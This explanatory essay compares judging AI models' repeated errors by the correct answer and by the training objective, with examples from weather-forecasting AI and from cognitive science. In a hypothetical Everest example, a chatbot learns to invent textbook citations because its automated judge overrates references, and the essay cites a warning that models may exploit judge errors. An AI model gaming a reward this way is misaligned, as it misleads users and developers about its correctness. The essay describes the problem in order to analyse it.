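# Judging the systematic errors of AI models: by the correct answer or by the training objective

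## What is a systematic error, and what can it be measured against?

An error is systematic when it recurs in the same direction each time someone repeats the same measurement or asks the same question. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make such errors. A model may give the same wrong date for an event however often a user asks, or overrate long essays whenever a teacher uses it for marking. One can judge such an error by comparing the output with the correct answer or with what the model's developers trained it to do, which is not always the same as answering correctly.

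### Systematic error and variance

A person who weighs exactly 70 kg owns two bathroom scales. The high scale reads 72 kg every time. The jittery scale reads 68, 72, 72 and 68 kg on four tries. Every reading is 2 kg off, but the jittery scale's four readings average 70 kg, which is correct, while the high scale's average stays at 72 kg however many readings the person takes. The high scale has a systematic error of 2 kg and no variance, which is the part of error that changes from one trial to the next. The jittery scale has variance but no systematic error.

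Statisticians combine the two in the average squared error, which equals the square of the systematic error plus the variance. This is 4 + 0 for the high scale and 0 + 4 for the jittery scale. A scale with both faults might read 70, 74, 74 and 70 kg, with squared errors of 0, 16, 16 and 0, which average 8, or 4 + 4. This scale is exactly right half the time but still has a systematic error of 2 kg, because systematic error is a property of the average reading, not of any single reading.

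NIST's *TN 1297* (1994), a guide to measurement uncertainty from the US standards institute, defines systematic error as the mean of an infinite number of repeated measurements minus the true value, and random error as a single result minus that same mean. The JCGM, the international committee that maintains the standard vocabulary of measurement, notes that the reference for random error is the average of the readings themselves, while the reference for systematic error has to come from outside: a true value, a very accurate measurement standard, or a value that people have agreed to use. Someone who owns only the high scale sees 72 every time and cannot tell that anything is wrong.

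Repeating a measurement neither removes nor reduces its systematic error, as the Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program at the US National Cancer Institute notes about questionnaires in which people report their own diets. A correction can reduce the error. Someone who knows that a scale reads 2 kg high can subtract 2 kg, although NIST cautions that the compensation is never complete, because nobody knows the systematic error perfectly.

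Many people call systematic error "bias", but that word also covers unfair treatment of social groups and the habits of thought that psychologists call cognitive biases, so "systematic error" is less ambiguous.

Repeating a trial with an AI model usually means asking the same model the same question again. The answers can differ because most language models choose their words partly at random. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction between systematic error and variance to multiple-choice tests. A systematic error is a tendency to pick one particular wrong option, and variance is a tendency to pick inconsistently among the options.

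Errors often do not average out across models, because different models tend to make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that, on a test of Colombian law, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds the same pattern more widely. On questions with three wrong options, two models that erred at random would choose the same wrong option on a third of the questions they both got wrong. Real models agreed substantially more often than that, and the more accurate ones agreed the most.

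Another possible explanation for that last detail is that accurate models sometimes agree on an answer marked wrong because it is correct and the answer key is wrong.

### The ground truth and the answer key

The ground truth is the correct answer, or the actual state of affairs, with which someone compares an output. The term comes from remote sensing, where surveyors visit a site to check what a satellite image appears to show. Evaluators of AI models can rarely do the equivalent for every question, so they use an answer key, a record of answers that stands in for the ground truth in a test. The person or machine that produced the key may have made mistakes. For a spam filter, the key is a set of labels that people have put on emails, and two sensible people can label the same newsletter differently. Metrologists have a similar problem. NIST notes that, since no one can determine the true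 value of a quantity, people sometimes use a conventional value in practice.

Some tasks have no single correct answer. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, sorts the references that evaluators use into four kinds: an objective value such as a gold-standard answer, a rubric that a human or an AI scorer applies, the subjective judgement of people (or of an automated system that encodes it), and no reference at all. Unlike a sum, which has an objective value, a letter of condolence has at best a rubric, and it is much less clear how far a given letter is from correct. When Hägele and colleagues gave models open-ended questions about safety, they reported only the variance of the answers, because the systematic part of the error was not well defined without a target.

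### The training objective

The training objective is the quantity that training raises or lowers. Developers call it a loss when lower is better and a reward when higher is better. A language model is a network of simple units with adjustable connections, and training gradually changes the strength of those connections to improve the loss or reward. Most current models are trained in two broad stages with different objectives.

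In pretraining, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text (strictly, the next token, which may be a piece of a word). It assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that did. The loss is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 3.0 if it was 5%. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months of computing on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The loss measures the model's predictions only against the text. If a web page names Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that predicted "Sydney" scores better on that page than one that predicted "Canberra", even though Canberra is the capital.

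*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), a study of how people assess chatbots' answers, makes the stronger claim that objectives of this sort inherently reward coherence and plausibility over factual truth. The study takes this claim from earlier literature without testing it, and the definition of the loss does not quite support it. Where most texts on a subject are accurate, the true continuation is also the likely one, so the loss favours it.

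In post-training, the later stages of training, developers use examples, human preferences or automatic checks to shape how the model answers. They may train it further on a chosen set of examples, which is called supervised fine-tuning, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes two forms of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards outputs that match people's preferences, while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards suits tasks that call for factual correctness, such as mathematics and programming. These objectives differ in how closely they match the ground truth. A program that compares a sum with its known result comes close to it, whereas a human rater gives an opinion, which may be mistaken.

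Developers can also have another language model do the rating. These judges have systematic errors of their own. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists eleven, including a preference for longer answers. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that when these judges supply the reward, the model in training may learn to exploit their errors without getting better at the task.

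A finished chatbot has therefore been trained on several objectives, so anyone who calls an answer good or bad "for the training objective" has to say which one they mean.

### Two standards and how they combine

An output can be measured by its distance from the correct answer (the ground-truth standard) or by how well it serves the training objective (the objective standard). It can do well or badly on each, so there are four combinations.

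Suppose a user asks a chatbot at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest, and the developers train the chatbot on scores from an automated judge that overrates answers with references. The correct answer is about 70 °C, because the air pressure is so low. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* gives a similar hypothetical case from telecommunications, in which a judge might score an answer with invented citations of technical standards above a correct answer with none.

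| | Good for the training objective | Bad for the training objective |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | The chatbot answers "about 70 °C" and cites a real physics textbook. The judge gives a high mark. | The chatbot answers "about 70 °C" and stops. The judge gives a low mark for the missing reference. |
| **Wrong** | The chatbot answers "100 °C, as everywhere" and cites a textbook that does not exist. The judge gives a high mark. | The chatbot answers "100 °C" and stops. The judge gives a low mark. |

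The standards agree about the answer that cites a real textbook and about the bare "100 °C", but they disagree about the other two answers. The one citing an invented textbook fails by the ground-truth standard but succeeds by the objective standard. If the judge overrates references on every topic, training will push the chatbot towards inventing them on every topic, which makes the error systematic. The bare "about 70 °C" is true, but training discourages it.

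The same answer can count as an error under one training objective and not under another. If the developers replace the judge with a program that looks up each reference, the chatbot starts to lose marks for the invented textbook, but the correct boiling point of water on Everest stays the same. The two standards can also disagree when the judge makes no mistakes, because training improves an average over many cases, and the way of answering that has the best average can still be wrong in some of them.

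### What the evaluator wants to know

Burden and colleagues identify three motives for evaluating AI models in the work they surveyed: comparing systems, understanding why they behave as they do, and gaining assurance that they are reliable within known limits. For systematic errors, it is useful to divide the purposes slightly differently, into deciding whether to rely on a system, explaining and predicting its errors, and repairing it.

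A hospital deciding whether to let a chatbot answer patients' messages needs to know how often the answers are wrong, how wrong, and in which direction. A wrong dose can harm a patient even if the chatbot earned a high reward in training. This seems to favour the ground-truth standard, though a score against an answer key may not be enough either. Even with a perfect key, a test can consist of questions that the hospital's patients never bring up. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) argues that current evaluations, which grew out of system development, are useful for optimising and comparing models but offer limited insight to organisations deciding whether to deploy one.

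A count of wrong answers is less useful to a researcher who wants to explain a model's errors and predict where new ones will appear. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) applies a long-standing idea from cognitive science to language models, that the function a system performs shapes the system. On this view, researchers should look first at the problem the model was trained to solve. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) recommends a similar method, rational analysis, which starts from the problem a system faces and works out what a good solution would look like. However, *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that developers tend to think they know what problem the model is solving because they specify the loss or reward themselves, yet researchers still fail to predict many capabilities and behaviours from the objective, the data and the architecture. Researchers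 therefore still need to test any hypothesis about errors that they derive from the objective.

Repairing an error also requires knowing what to change. The owner of the high scale can subtract 2 kg without knowing anything about its springs. The developers of the Everest chatbot have no such simple correction. More training with the same judge would reinforce the habit of inventing textbooks, so they need a different judge. If the chatbot had instead lacked the relevant fact, a new judge might only teach it to stop guessing, and the developers would have to supply the fact through more data or a search tool. An engineer may well need the ground truth to notice the error and the training objective to trace its cause. The best standard may depend on the purpose, and either one alone may not be enough.

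The choice matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, because the same repeated wrong answer can have different causes, which an answer key alone cannot distinguish. The system may be unable to do better with its information and computing power. Its developers may have trained it for something other than correct answers, as with the judge that overrates references. Or it may have learned something that its training did not reward, which is the most worrying case because its developers could not have foreseen it from the objective. Hägele and colleagues equate failures dominated by systematic error with the consistent pursuit of a wrong objective, but a model that merely lacks a fact can also give the same wrong answer every time.

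## Why would a well-trained system keep making the same mistake?

A system can earn the best possible score on its training objective and still repeatedly err in the same direction. This can happen whenever it is uncertain about the outcome. The answer with the best average score is then a compromise between several possible outcomes, and that compromise depends on the loss function used in training.

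### The best answer depends on the loss

Suppose that after a certain kind of evening, there is a 70% chance of no rain the next day, a 20% chance of 10 mm and a 10% chance of 50 mm. A forecaster knows only these probabilities and must predict a single amount.

If forecasts are scored by squared error, a forecast of x mm scores 221 + (x − 7)² on average. The 7 is the mean rainfall (0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.1 × 50), and the 221 is the variance of the rainfall, which no forecast can change. The best forecast is therefore 7 mm, even though it never rains exactly that amount. That is too high on seven days in ten and 43 mm too low on the wettest days.

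If the score is the absolute error, the distance in millimetres between the forecast and the actual rainfall, the best forecast is 0 mm. Raising it to 1 mm would make it 1 mm worse on the 70% of days that stay dry and 1 mm better on the other 30%, so the average error would grow by 0.4 mm. Raising a forecast lowers the average error only while more than half of the probability lies above it, so the best forecast under absolute error is always the median.

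Right-or-wrong scoring gives a point only for the exact amount, so the best forecast is the most probable amount, again 0 mm, which is right 70% of the time.

Log loss, which is used in pretraining, works differently because the forecaster states a probability for every outcome. If the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, stating them gives an average loss of 0.80, while stating 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 gives 0.97. No other set of probabilities gives a lower average loss than the true one. A language model therefore minimizes its pretraining loss by giving each possible next word its true probability.

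A loss can also penalize underestimates and overestimates differently. If each millimetre of rain above the forecast counts four times as much as each millimetre below it, the best forecast under that loss is the 80th percentile, because 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Here that is 10 mm.

| Loss | Best answer | Best forecast in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | The mean | 7 mm |
| Absolute error | The median | 0 mm |
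| Absolute error, with too-low forecasts costing four times as much | The 80th percentile | 10 mm |
| Right or wrong | The most probable outcome | 0 mm |
| Log loss | The whole distribution | 70% for 0 mm, 20% for 10 mm, 10% for 50 mm |

The 7 mm forecast has no systematic error over all days because its errors cancel out. The 0 mm forecast is 7 mm too low on average, although it is exactly right far more often.

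An evaluator who uses one loss to judge a forecast made to minimize another can reach absurd conclusions. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared several imaginary forecasters. A statistician who knew the process forecast the true mean each day, and a pessimist forecast 0.05 every day. The statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61) but the higher absolute error (0.97 against 0.96). A third forecaster, who knew the process as well as the statistician did but forecast the median, had an absolute error of 0.86.

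The problem also occurs outside simulations. In three surveys that Gneiting cites, between 44% and 52% of business respondents used percentage error, which divides each error by the actual value. The best forecast by this measure is lower than the median, so a company that uses it to judge sales forecasts rewards its forecasters for predicting low.

### Shrinkage towards the prior

Noisy evidence can also cause consistent errors. Suppose the apples from an orchard weigh 100 g on average, with a standard deviation of 15 g. A worker weighs each apple once on a jittery scale, whose readings scatter around the true weight, also with a standard deviation of 15 g. If the worker records each reading unadjusted, the mean squared error is 15², or 225 g².

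The worker can do better by moving each reading part of the way towards 100, so that the estimate is 100 + k × (reading − 100), with k between 0 and 1. The estimate contains a fraction k of the scale's noise, which contributes 225k² to the mean squared error. It also misses a fraction 1 − k of the apple's real distance from 100 g, which contributes 225(1 − k)². The total is 225 both when k is 1 (trusting the scale completely) and when k is 0 (ignoring it). It is lowest when k is ½, where each part is 56.25 and the total is 112.5, half the error of the raw readings.

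Statisticians call this shrinkage because the estimate shrinks towards the prior, which here is the weight the worker expects before weighing an apple. If the weights and the noise both follow bell curves, no other rule does better with a single reading.

Shrinkage improves the estimates overall but makes them worse for the heaviest apples. An apple that truly weighs 130 g gives readings that average 130, so its estimates average 115. Its mean squared error is 15² + 56.25, or about 281, compared with 225 for the plain reading. Shrinkage improves the estimates only for apples within 26 g of the average, but if the weights follow a bell curve, that is about 92% of them.

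Whether the estimates count as biased depends on how you group the apples. Apples that read 130 g on the worker's scale weigh 115 g on average, so the estimate of 115 g is right on average for that group. The worker can group apples only by the scale's readings, but an evaluator with an accurate scale can group them by true weight and will find that the worker underestimates heavy apples and overestimates light ones.

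Better evidence reduces the error. With the average of four readings, the best k rises to 0.8 and the estimate for the 130 g apple averages 124 g. A wrong prior increases the error. If a crate arrives from an orchard where apples average 130 g, the worker's old rule will underestimate them by 15 g on average, and there is no longer any gain to justify the error. Whether the prior suits the cases also matters when cognitive scientists use shrinkage to explain human illusions and biases of judgement.

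### Unequal costs

A town has to decide when to sound its flood siren. A missed flood does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, so if a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a miss does 9. If the probability of a flood is p, staying silent does 9p units of harm on average and sounding the siren does 1 − p. Sounding the siren does less harm on average when 1 − p is less than 9p, or when p is above 0.1. In general, the threshold is the harm from a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms from a false alarm and a miss.

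On 100 evenings when the probability is 0.2, the siren will sound 100 times and be wrong 80 times, for a total loss of 80. If it stayed silent, it would be right 80 times, but the 20 missed floods would bring the loss to 180. An evaluator who counted only errors would recommend turning the siren off.

The calculation assumes that each false alarm does as much harm as the one before. If residents start to ignore the siren after the tenth false alarm, later ones do more harm, and the town should raise the threshold.

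### Four sources of the gap between output and truth

The rain example can show why an output differs from the truth. Suppose a model trained on squared error can forecast only whole centimetres, and after training it always forecasts 0 mm for that day. Its average squared error is 270.

Of that, 221 comes from unavoidable uncertainty, because even the forecaster with the true probabilities cannot do better. Another 9 comes from the model's limits, because it cannot output 7 mm and its best available forecast, 10 mm, scores 230. In real systems, these limits are usually too little training data, missing measurements or too small a network. The remaining 40 arises because training stopped before the model learned to forecast 10 mm, which it could have done.

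The attainable optimum is 230, the best score on the training objective that any system with the same information and limits could reach. Only the 40 above 230 counts as a failure when the system is judged by that objective.

To see a mismatch between the objective and accuracy, someone has to count how often the forecast is exactly right, because this sum is in units of the objective. The badly trained model forecasts 0 mm and is right on 70% of days, while a perfectly trained one would forecast 10 mm and be right on only 20%. If users care about exact amounts, the developers chose the wrong loss, and better training would make the forecasts worse for those users.

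It is not always clear whether an error comes from unavoidable limits or from poor training. An evaluator who counts the computing budget as a limit may say that a model did as well as it could, even though another month of training would have improved it. What is impossible to predict also changes over time, since a new satellite can make tomorrow's rain easier to forecast.

### Why AI weather models blur their forecasts

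Weather forecasting is a good place to see these effects in real AI systems, because the outcome arrives within days and meteorologists measure it carefully. AI weather models learn from decades of past weather. GraphCast, one of the best known, takes two recent states of the global atmosphere, predicts the state six hours later, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. Its developers trained it to minimize the mean squared error between predicted and recorded weather.

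Squared error penalizes a storm forecast in the wrong place twice, for missing the storm where it hit and for predicting one where it didn't. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. Suppose a storm will hit one of two towns, with equal chances, and raise the wind there by 20 m/s. Forecasting the full storm for one town gives a squared error of 0 if the guess is right and 800 (20² + 20²) if it is wrong, or 400 on average. Forecasting no storm also gives 400. Forecasting an extra 10 m/s in both towns gives 200 every time. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is therefore a weak storm in both towns, which cannot happen and which understates the peak increase in wind by half.

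Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) put this into a formula in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*. If the real weather has a standard deviation of 1, and the forecast has a standard deviation of s and a correlation of r with the weather, the mean squared error is s² + 1 − 2sr. This is lowest when s equals r, which is another example of shrinkage. With a correlation of 0.5, the best forecast has only half the variation of real weather and an error of 0.75, while a forecast with realistic variation has an error of 1. Small features and distant days are harder to predict, so the blurring is strongest for small features several days ahead.

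The model's behaviour during training fits the formula. Subich and colleagues followed temperature patterns with a wavelength of about 400 km in a coarser version of GraphCast. The strength of the predicted patterns relative to the real ones closely tracked the correlation between the two. The model first smoothed these patterns, then partly sharpened them as it learned to predict them. At least in this respect, its blurred forecasts were close to the best it could do on its objective, given how much it could predict.

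If the loss causes the blurring, a different loss should remove it. Subich and colleagues designed one that scores the strength of the patterns at each scale separately from how well they line up with the real ones, so weakening patterns whose position the model can't predict no longer improves its score. They then trained an existing copy of GraphCast further on this loss. This took about 26 days of computing on a single graphics processor, compared with about a year to train similar models from scratch.

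The effective resolution, the size of the smallest features that the model represents realistically, improved from 1,250 km to 160 km, but the two figures are based on different criteria. The old model's figure is the scale at which five-day forecasts had lost a quarter of the real variation, and the new model's is the scale at which long forecasts began to show too much variation.

In forecasts from the summer of 2022, the original GraphCast made tropical cyclones too weak, and the error grew the further ahead it forecast. The retrained version removed this extra weakness at longer range and predicted the cyclones' positions about as accurately as the original. Its forecasts of extreme surface winds were also more realistic. The original's forecasts of extreme temperatures were already realistic.

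The formula implies that realistic variation increases squared error whenever the correlation is below 1, so someone who ranked forecasts by that score alone would tend to prefer the blurred ones. *Evaluation of Machine-Learning Weather Models in Reproducing Mesoscale Tornado-Favorable Convective Environments* (2026) gives an example from Pangu-Weather, a model trained on absolute error. On one quantity relevant to tornadoes, measured as a pressure in hectopascals (hPa), Pangu-Weather had the smallest typical error of the models compared, 37.8 hPa against 50.3 for another model, FuXi, and almost no average bias. Yet it compressed the variation of that quantity by 9.7%, against 1.0% for FuXi, and was worse at detecting high values. Its detection score, which counts hits as a share of all hits, misses and false alarms, was 0.351 against FuXi's 0.536. Compression is probably not the whole explanation,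 because FuXi's values were about 15 hPa too high on average, which may have helped it detect high values.

### Record-breaking weather

Blurring matters most when the weather is extreme. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared AI models with HRES, a model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts that calculates the weather from physical equations. They used cases from 2020 in which the weather at a point on land broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and month. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though the same event was often counted at several neighbouring points. Over all days, most of the AI models forecast temperature more accurately than HRES. On the records, however, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time (how far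 ahead the forecast is made), and the AI models predicted too few records and too mild ones.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a test using only days when a record fell never penalises a model for predicting records that do not happen. They added tests that take false alarms into account, and HRES still performed best. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares an author with the earlier study, found a more mixed result for 2022. HRES was again best when only actual records counted, but it did considerably worse than the AI models at longer lead times under a score that also penalises false alarms.

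The rates that Biegert and colleagues report for heat records show why. For every 100 records that occurred, they work out as follows:

| Model | Records caught | Records missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics) | 53 | 47 | 99 |
| GraphCast (AI) | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Aurora (AI) | 27 | 73 | 11 |
| Pangu-Weather (AI) | 18 | 82 | 18 |

As with the flood siren, which model is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two count equally, Aurora's errors total 84 and HRES's total 146. If a miss counts nine times as much, the totals are about 670 for Aurora and about 520 for HRES. The models tie when a miss counts a little over three times as much as a false alarm. The score on which the AI models did well can instead penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size.

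This comparison assumes that users take each forecast at face value, but they don't have to. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly the same amount of information about extremes and differed mostly in how they expressed it. Someone who knows that Aurora understates heat could issue a warning when its forecast comes close to the record, without waiting for it to exceed it.

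Another remedy is to use a probabilistic model, which produces many possible forecasts, called an ensemble, instead of a single figure. The share of them that break the record serves as the probability of a record. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested two such models, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, against the European Centre's physics-based ensemble on heat in 2022. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 for a record, 0 for none). For record heat three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics ensemble by 24% and WeatherGen by 21%.

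The AI models also had fewer complete misses. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2 and 11–21% for WeatherGen. Much of the physics ensemble's error came from overconfidence. A simple statistical correction, fitted to its forecasts from earlier years, reduced its complete misses to 9–16%, but the corrected forecasts still had worse Brier scores than the AI models.

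The AI models' advantage depends on which data the forecasts are checked against. The improvement for records three days ahead fell to 10% and 7% when checked against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. At the same lead time, the physics ensemble had the better Brier score when the reference was ERA5, a widely used reconstruction of past weather. The study also covers only one year and one variable, so it doesn't show how the models compare on storms or heavy rain.

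Researchers disagree about why single-figure AI forecasts understate records. Wessel and colleagues attribute it largely to the loss, since a model trained on squared error forecasts the mean of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the extremes. Zhang and colleagues put more weight on the limits of the data. They argue that the models interpolate between past weather patterns and behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in training. Their evidence is that the errors grow almost linearly with the margin by which a record is broken. But shrinkage also produces errors that grow linearly. In the apple example, the estimate is too low by half the amount by which the apple's weight exceeds 100 g.

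They also found that the gap between HRES and the AI models was widest at short lead times, when the outcome is least uncertain and squared error should cause the least blurring. This suggests that the loss is not the only cause.

Zhang and colleagues thought probabilistic AI models would probably have similar trouble with records, because they learn from the same historical data. In tests by Wessel and colleagues, any such trouble did not make the AI models worse overall than the physics ensemble. *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023* (2026) also counts against a firm cap. Its 7,424 AI simulations of that summer included heat extremes beyond those in both the observations and a traditional ensemble. However, such a large ensemble is bound to contain more unusual cases than a small one, and there are no observations to check simulated heatwaves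 that never happened. A more direct test, which Wessel and colleagues recommend, is to remove extreme events from the training data, retrain the model and measure how much worse its forecasts of extremes become.

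## How do cognitive scientists explain human errors as optimal compromises?

Subich and colleagues could trace GraphCast's blurred storms to its loss because its developers had written that loss down. A human error is an optimal compromise if it comes from a way of responding that is wrong in some cases but gives the best result overall. To test for one, cognitive scientists have to guess what the mind is optimising, since nobody has written that down, then work out the best response and check whether people respond that way. Researchers have explained such errors by uncertain evidence, the limits of thought and memory, and the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others.

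### Starting from the problem

The neuroscientist David Marr argued that one can describe an information-processing system at three levels. For a pocket calculator, the computational level is the problem it solves, such as adding 7 and 5. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as converting the numbers to binary and carrying digits. The implementation level is the circuitry. Someone who has studied only the circuits can't tell whether an answer of 13 is a fault, because that depends on what the calculator is for.

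The psychologist John Anderson turned the computational level into a method called rational analysis. A researcher specifies a goal, an environment and perhaps some mental limits, works out the behaviour that would best achieve the goal, and compares it with what people or animals do.

Suppose a bird gets 10 berries from a bush in the first minute, 6 in the second, 3 in the third and 1 in the fourth, and then needs a minute to fly to the next bush. If its goal is to eat as many berries per minute as possible, it should leave after two minutes. That gives it 16 berries every three minutes, or 5.3 a minute, compared with 5 if it leaves after one minute and 4.75 if it leaves after three. An observer who counts the four berries left on each bush would think the bird was careless.

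The analysis also predicts that if the next bush is four minutes away, the bird will stay for three minutes, because 19 berries in seven minutes is slightly better than 16 in six. If real birds stay for two minutes regardless of the distance, the researcher has misjudged the goal, the environment or the limits, or the birds are not optimising.

Rational analysis need not assume that the bird is perfect. In *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017), a published debate about rationality, the cognitive scientists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford point out that such explanations usually claim only a local optimum. Switching bushes a little earlier or later would not help the bird, but some quite different way of feeding might. Similarly, almost any small change to the lens or cornea would worsen the eye's optics, although the eye is not an ideal optical instrument.

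The bird example leaves out the effort of deciding when to leave. For people, the effort of making a decision can be enormous. The economist Herbert Simon pointed out that finding the best move in chess would mean considering about 10¹²⁰ continuations. He concluded that people have bounded rationality and often settle for an option that is good enough.

Resource-rational analysis is a way to understand human cognition as the optimal use of limited computational resources (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020, *Resource-rational analysis*). The researcher specifies the basic operations that a mind can perform and the resources each one uses, then looks for the procedure that best balances giving good answers against using few resources. The researcher then compares human behavior with the best that a mind with those operations could do, which may be well short of a perfect answer.

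### Uncertain evidence: why faint patterns look slow

When two striped patterns drift across a screen at the same speed, people judge the one with fainter stripes to be slower. In *Motion illusions as optimal percepts*, Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson (2002) mention that this illusion may be why drivers tend to speed up in fog. The researchers explain the illusion by assuming that the visual system's measurements are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. The expectation of slow motion is a prior, like the orchard worker's expectation that an apple weighs 100 g, but it is centred on a speed of zero.

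The best estimate is therefore the measured speed multiplied by a fraction, k, which shrinks it towards zero. This fraction is the variance of the prior divided by the sum of the variances of the prior and the noise. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 6 degrees of visual angle per second, and the noise for a bold pattern has a standard deviation of 2. Then k is 36/(36 + 4), or 0.9, and a bold pattern moving at 10 degrees per second appears, on average, to move at 9.

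If the contrast falls to a third, the brightness at each point changes only a third as much when the stripes pass, but the noise in the brightness measurements stays the same, so the noise in the speed measurement triples to 6 degrees per second. Then k is 36/(36 + 36), or 0.5, and the same motion looks like 5 degrees per second. As with the apples, this halves the mean squared error if the prior is accurate, but it makes fast, faint patterns look much too slow.

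The same assumptions explain errors about direction. Someone looking at part of a straight edge through a small hole sees only its motion at right angles to the edge, because sliding the edge along its own length changes nothing in view. The sides of a thin rhombus are nearly parallel, so when it moves horizontally, a slower diagonal motion fits the noisy measurements almost as well as the true one. A prior for slow speeds then favours the diagonal. People do see a thin, low-contrast rhombus move diagonally, but they see it move horizontally if its contrast is high. They see a fat rhombus move horizontally at either contrast. Earlier theories needed different rules for different shapes and contrasts.

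Weiss and colleagues showed three people a range of faint rhombuses, from thin to fat, 100 times each, and asked them to indicate the direction of motion with a mouse cursor. The model has one adjustable number, the ratio of the noise to the spread of the prior. The researchers set it by hand, and the model's predictions closely matched the reported directions. Making the number ten times larger or smaller changed the size of the illusion but not the overall pattern. No setting could make judgments more accurate for thin rhombuses than for fat ones, or for faint ones than for bold ones, so either result would have refuted the model.

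They also compared the model with data from earlier experiments. In one, people reported which way a group of tilted lines was moving. When the lines were faint, they did far worse than the roughly 50% correct that noise alone would have produced. The model makes the same mistake because the motion at right angles to the lines was slower than the true motion and pointed the opposite way vertically.

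The model did less well on the speed illusion itself, because it predicts that faint patterns look slower but does not match how the effect varies with contrast. A later version that used each person's measured sensitivity to contrast fitted better. Weiss and colleagues also adjusted the free number separately for each experiment. As a stricter test, they suggested checking whether the people who most underestimate the speed of faint patterns also make the largest errors about direction, as they should if each observer has one fixed value.

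A more basic problem is that they had no direct evidence for the prior. They concluded that many motion illusions result from a strategy that is "optimal under reasonable assumptions". Geisler, a vision scientist commenting in the same journal issue, wrote that the human visual system may be closer to optimal than researchers once believed. But predicting human errors well shows only that people behave as if they expect slow motion. Whether this expectation reduces their errors depends on how fast things actually move. On a motorway, where fast motion is normal, it may cause more errors than it prevents.

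### Limited thought: why estimates stay close to the first guess

Some errors remain even when people could improve their answers by thinking longer. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was above or below the number on the wheel. They then asked them to estimate the percentage. People who had seen a higher number gave higher estimates.

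Tversky and Kahneman called the starting number an anchor and proposed that people adjust away from it, but usually not far enough. People can also supply their own anchors. Americans asked to estimate the boiling point of water on Mount Everest often start from 212°F, the boiling point at sea level, and adjust down.

*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (Lieder, 2017) models adjustment as a series of small random changes to an estimate. A person is more likely to keep a change if it makes the estimate more plausible given what they know. After enough changes the anchor no longer matters, but each change takes time. In the model, the number of changes is the one that minimises the expected total loss from time spent and remaining error.

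A simplified example shows why the estimate stays biased. Suppose the anchor is 20 units from the estimate a person would reach with unlimited thought. Each adjustment halves the remaining distance but adds 3 penalty points, and each unit of remaining error adds 1. Keeping the anchor gives a total penalty of 20. One adjustment lowers it to 13 and two lower it to 11, but a third raises it to 11.5. The best choice is to stop after two adjustments, which leaves the estimate 5 units off, on the anchor's side. If each unit of error added 2 points instead, a third adjustment would be worth making but a fourth would not.

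Lieder, Griffiths and Huys (2018), in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, tested whether people respond to penalties for error and time. Participants predicted when a commuter would board a bus, given the timetable, the time the commuter reached the stop and the bus's departure times on ten earlier days. Each prediction could earn up to 100 points. In some rounds, participants lost 10 points for each unit of error, and in others there was no penalty for errors. The time penalty was either zero or 30 points a second.

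The first experiment had 24 participants after exclusions and provided no anchors, so Lieder and colleagues inferred each person's anchor from the pattern of predictions. The second had 43 participants, who first had to say whether the commuter would leave before or after a given time. The table shows how far the average prediction moved from the anchor towards the actual departure time.

| Costs in the round | No anchor provided | Anchor provided |
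|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Neither | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |

People adjusted most when they lost points only for errors and least when they lost points only for time spent, as the model predicts. Participants also predicted a longer delay when the provided anchor was late (12.06 minutes on average) than when it was early (10.03 minutes).

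However, bus delays are partly random, so even the best possible forecaster would overestimate short delays and underestimate long ones, as the orchard worker does with light and heavy apples. The failure to reach 100% therefore does not show that people stopped adjusting too early. The better evidence for anchoring is that people's adjustments changed with the costs and their predictions changed with the anchors.

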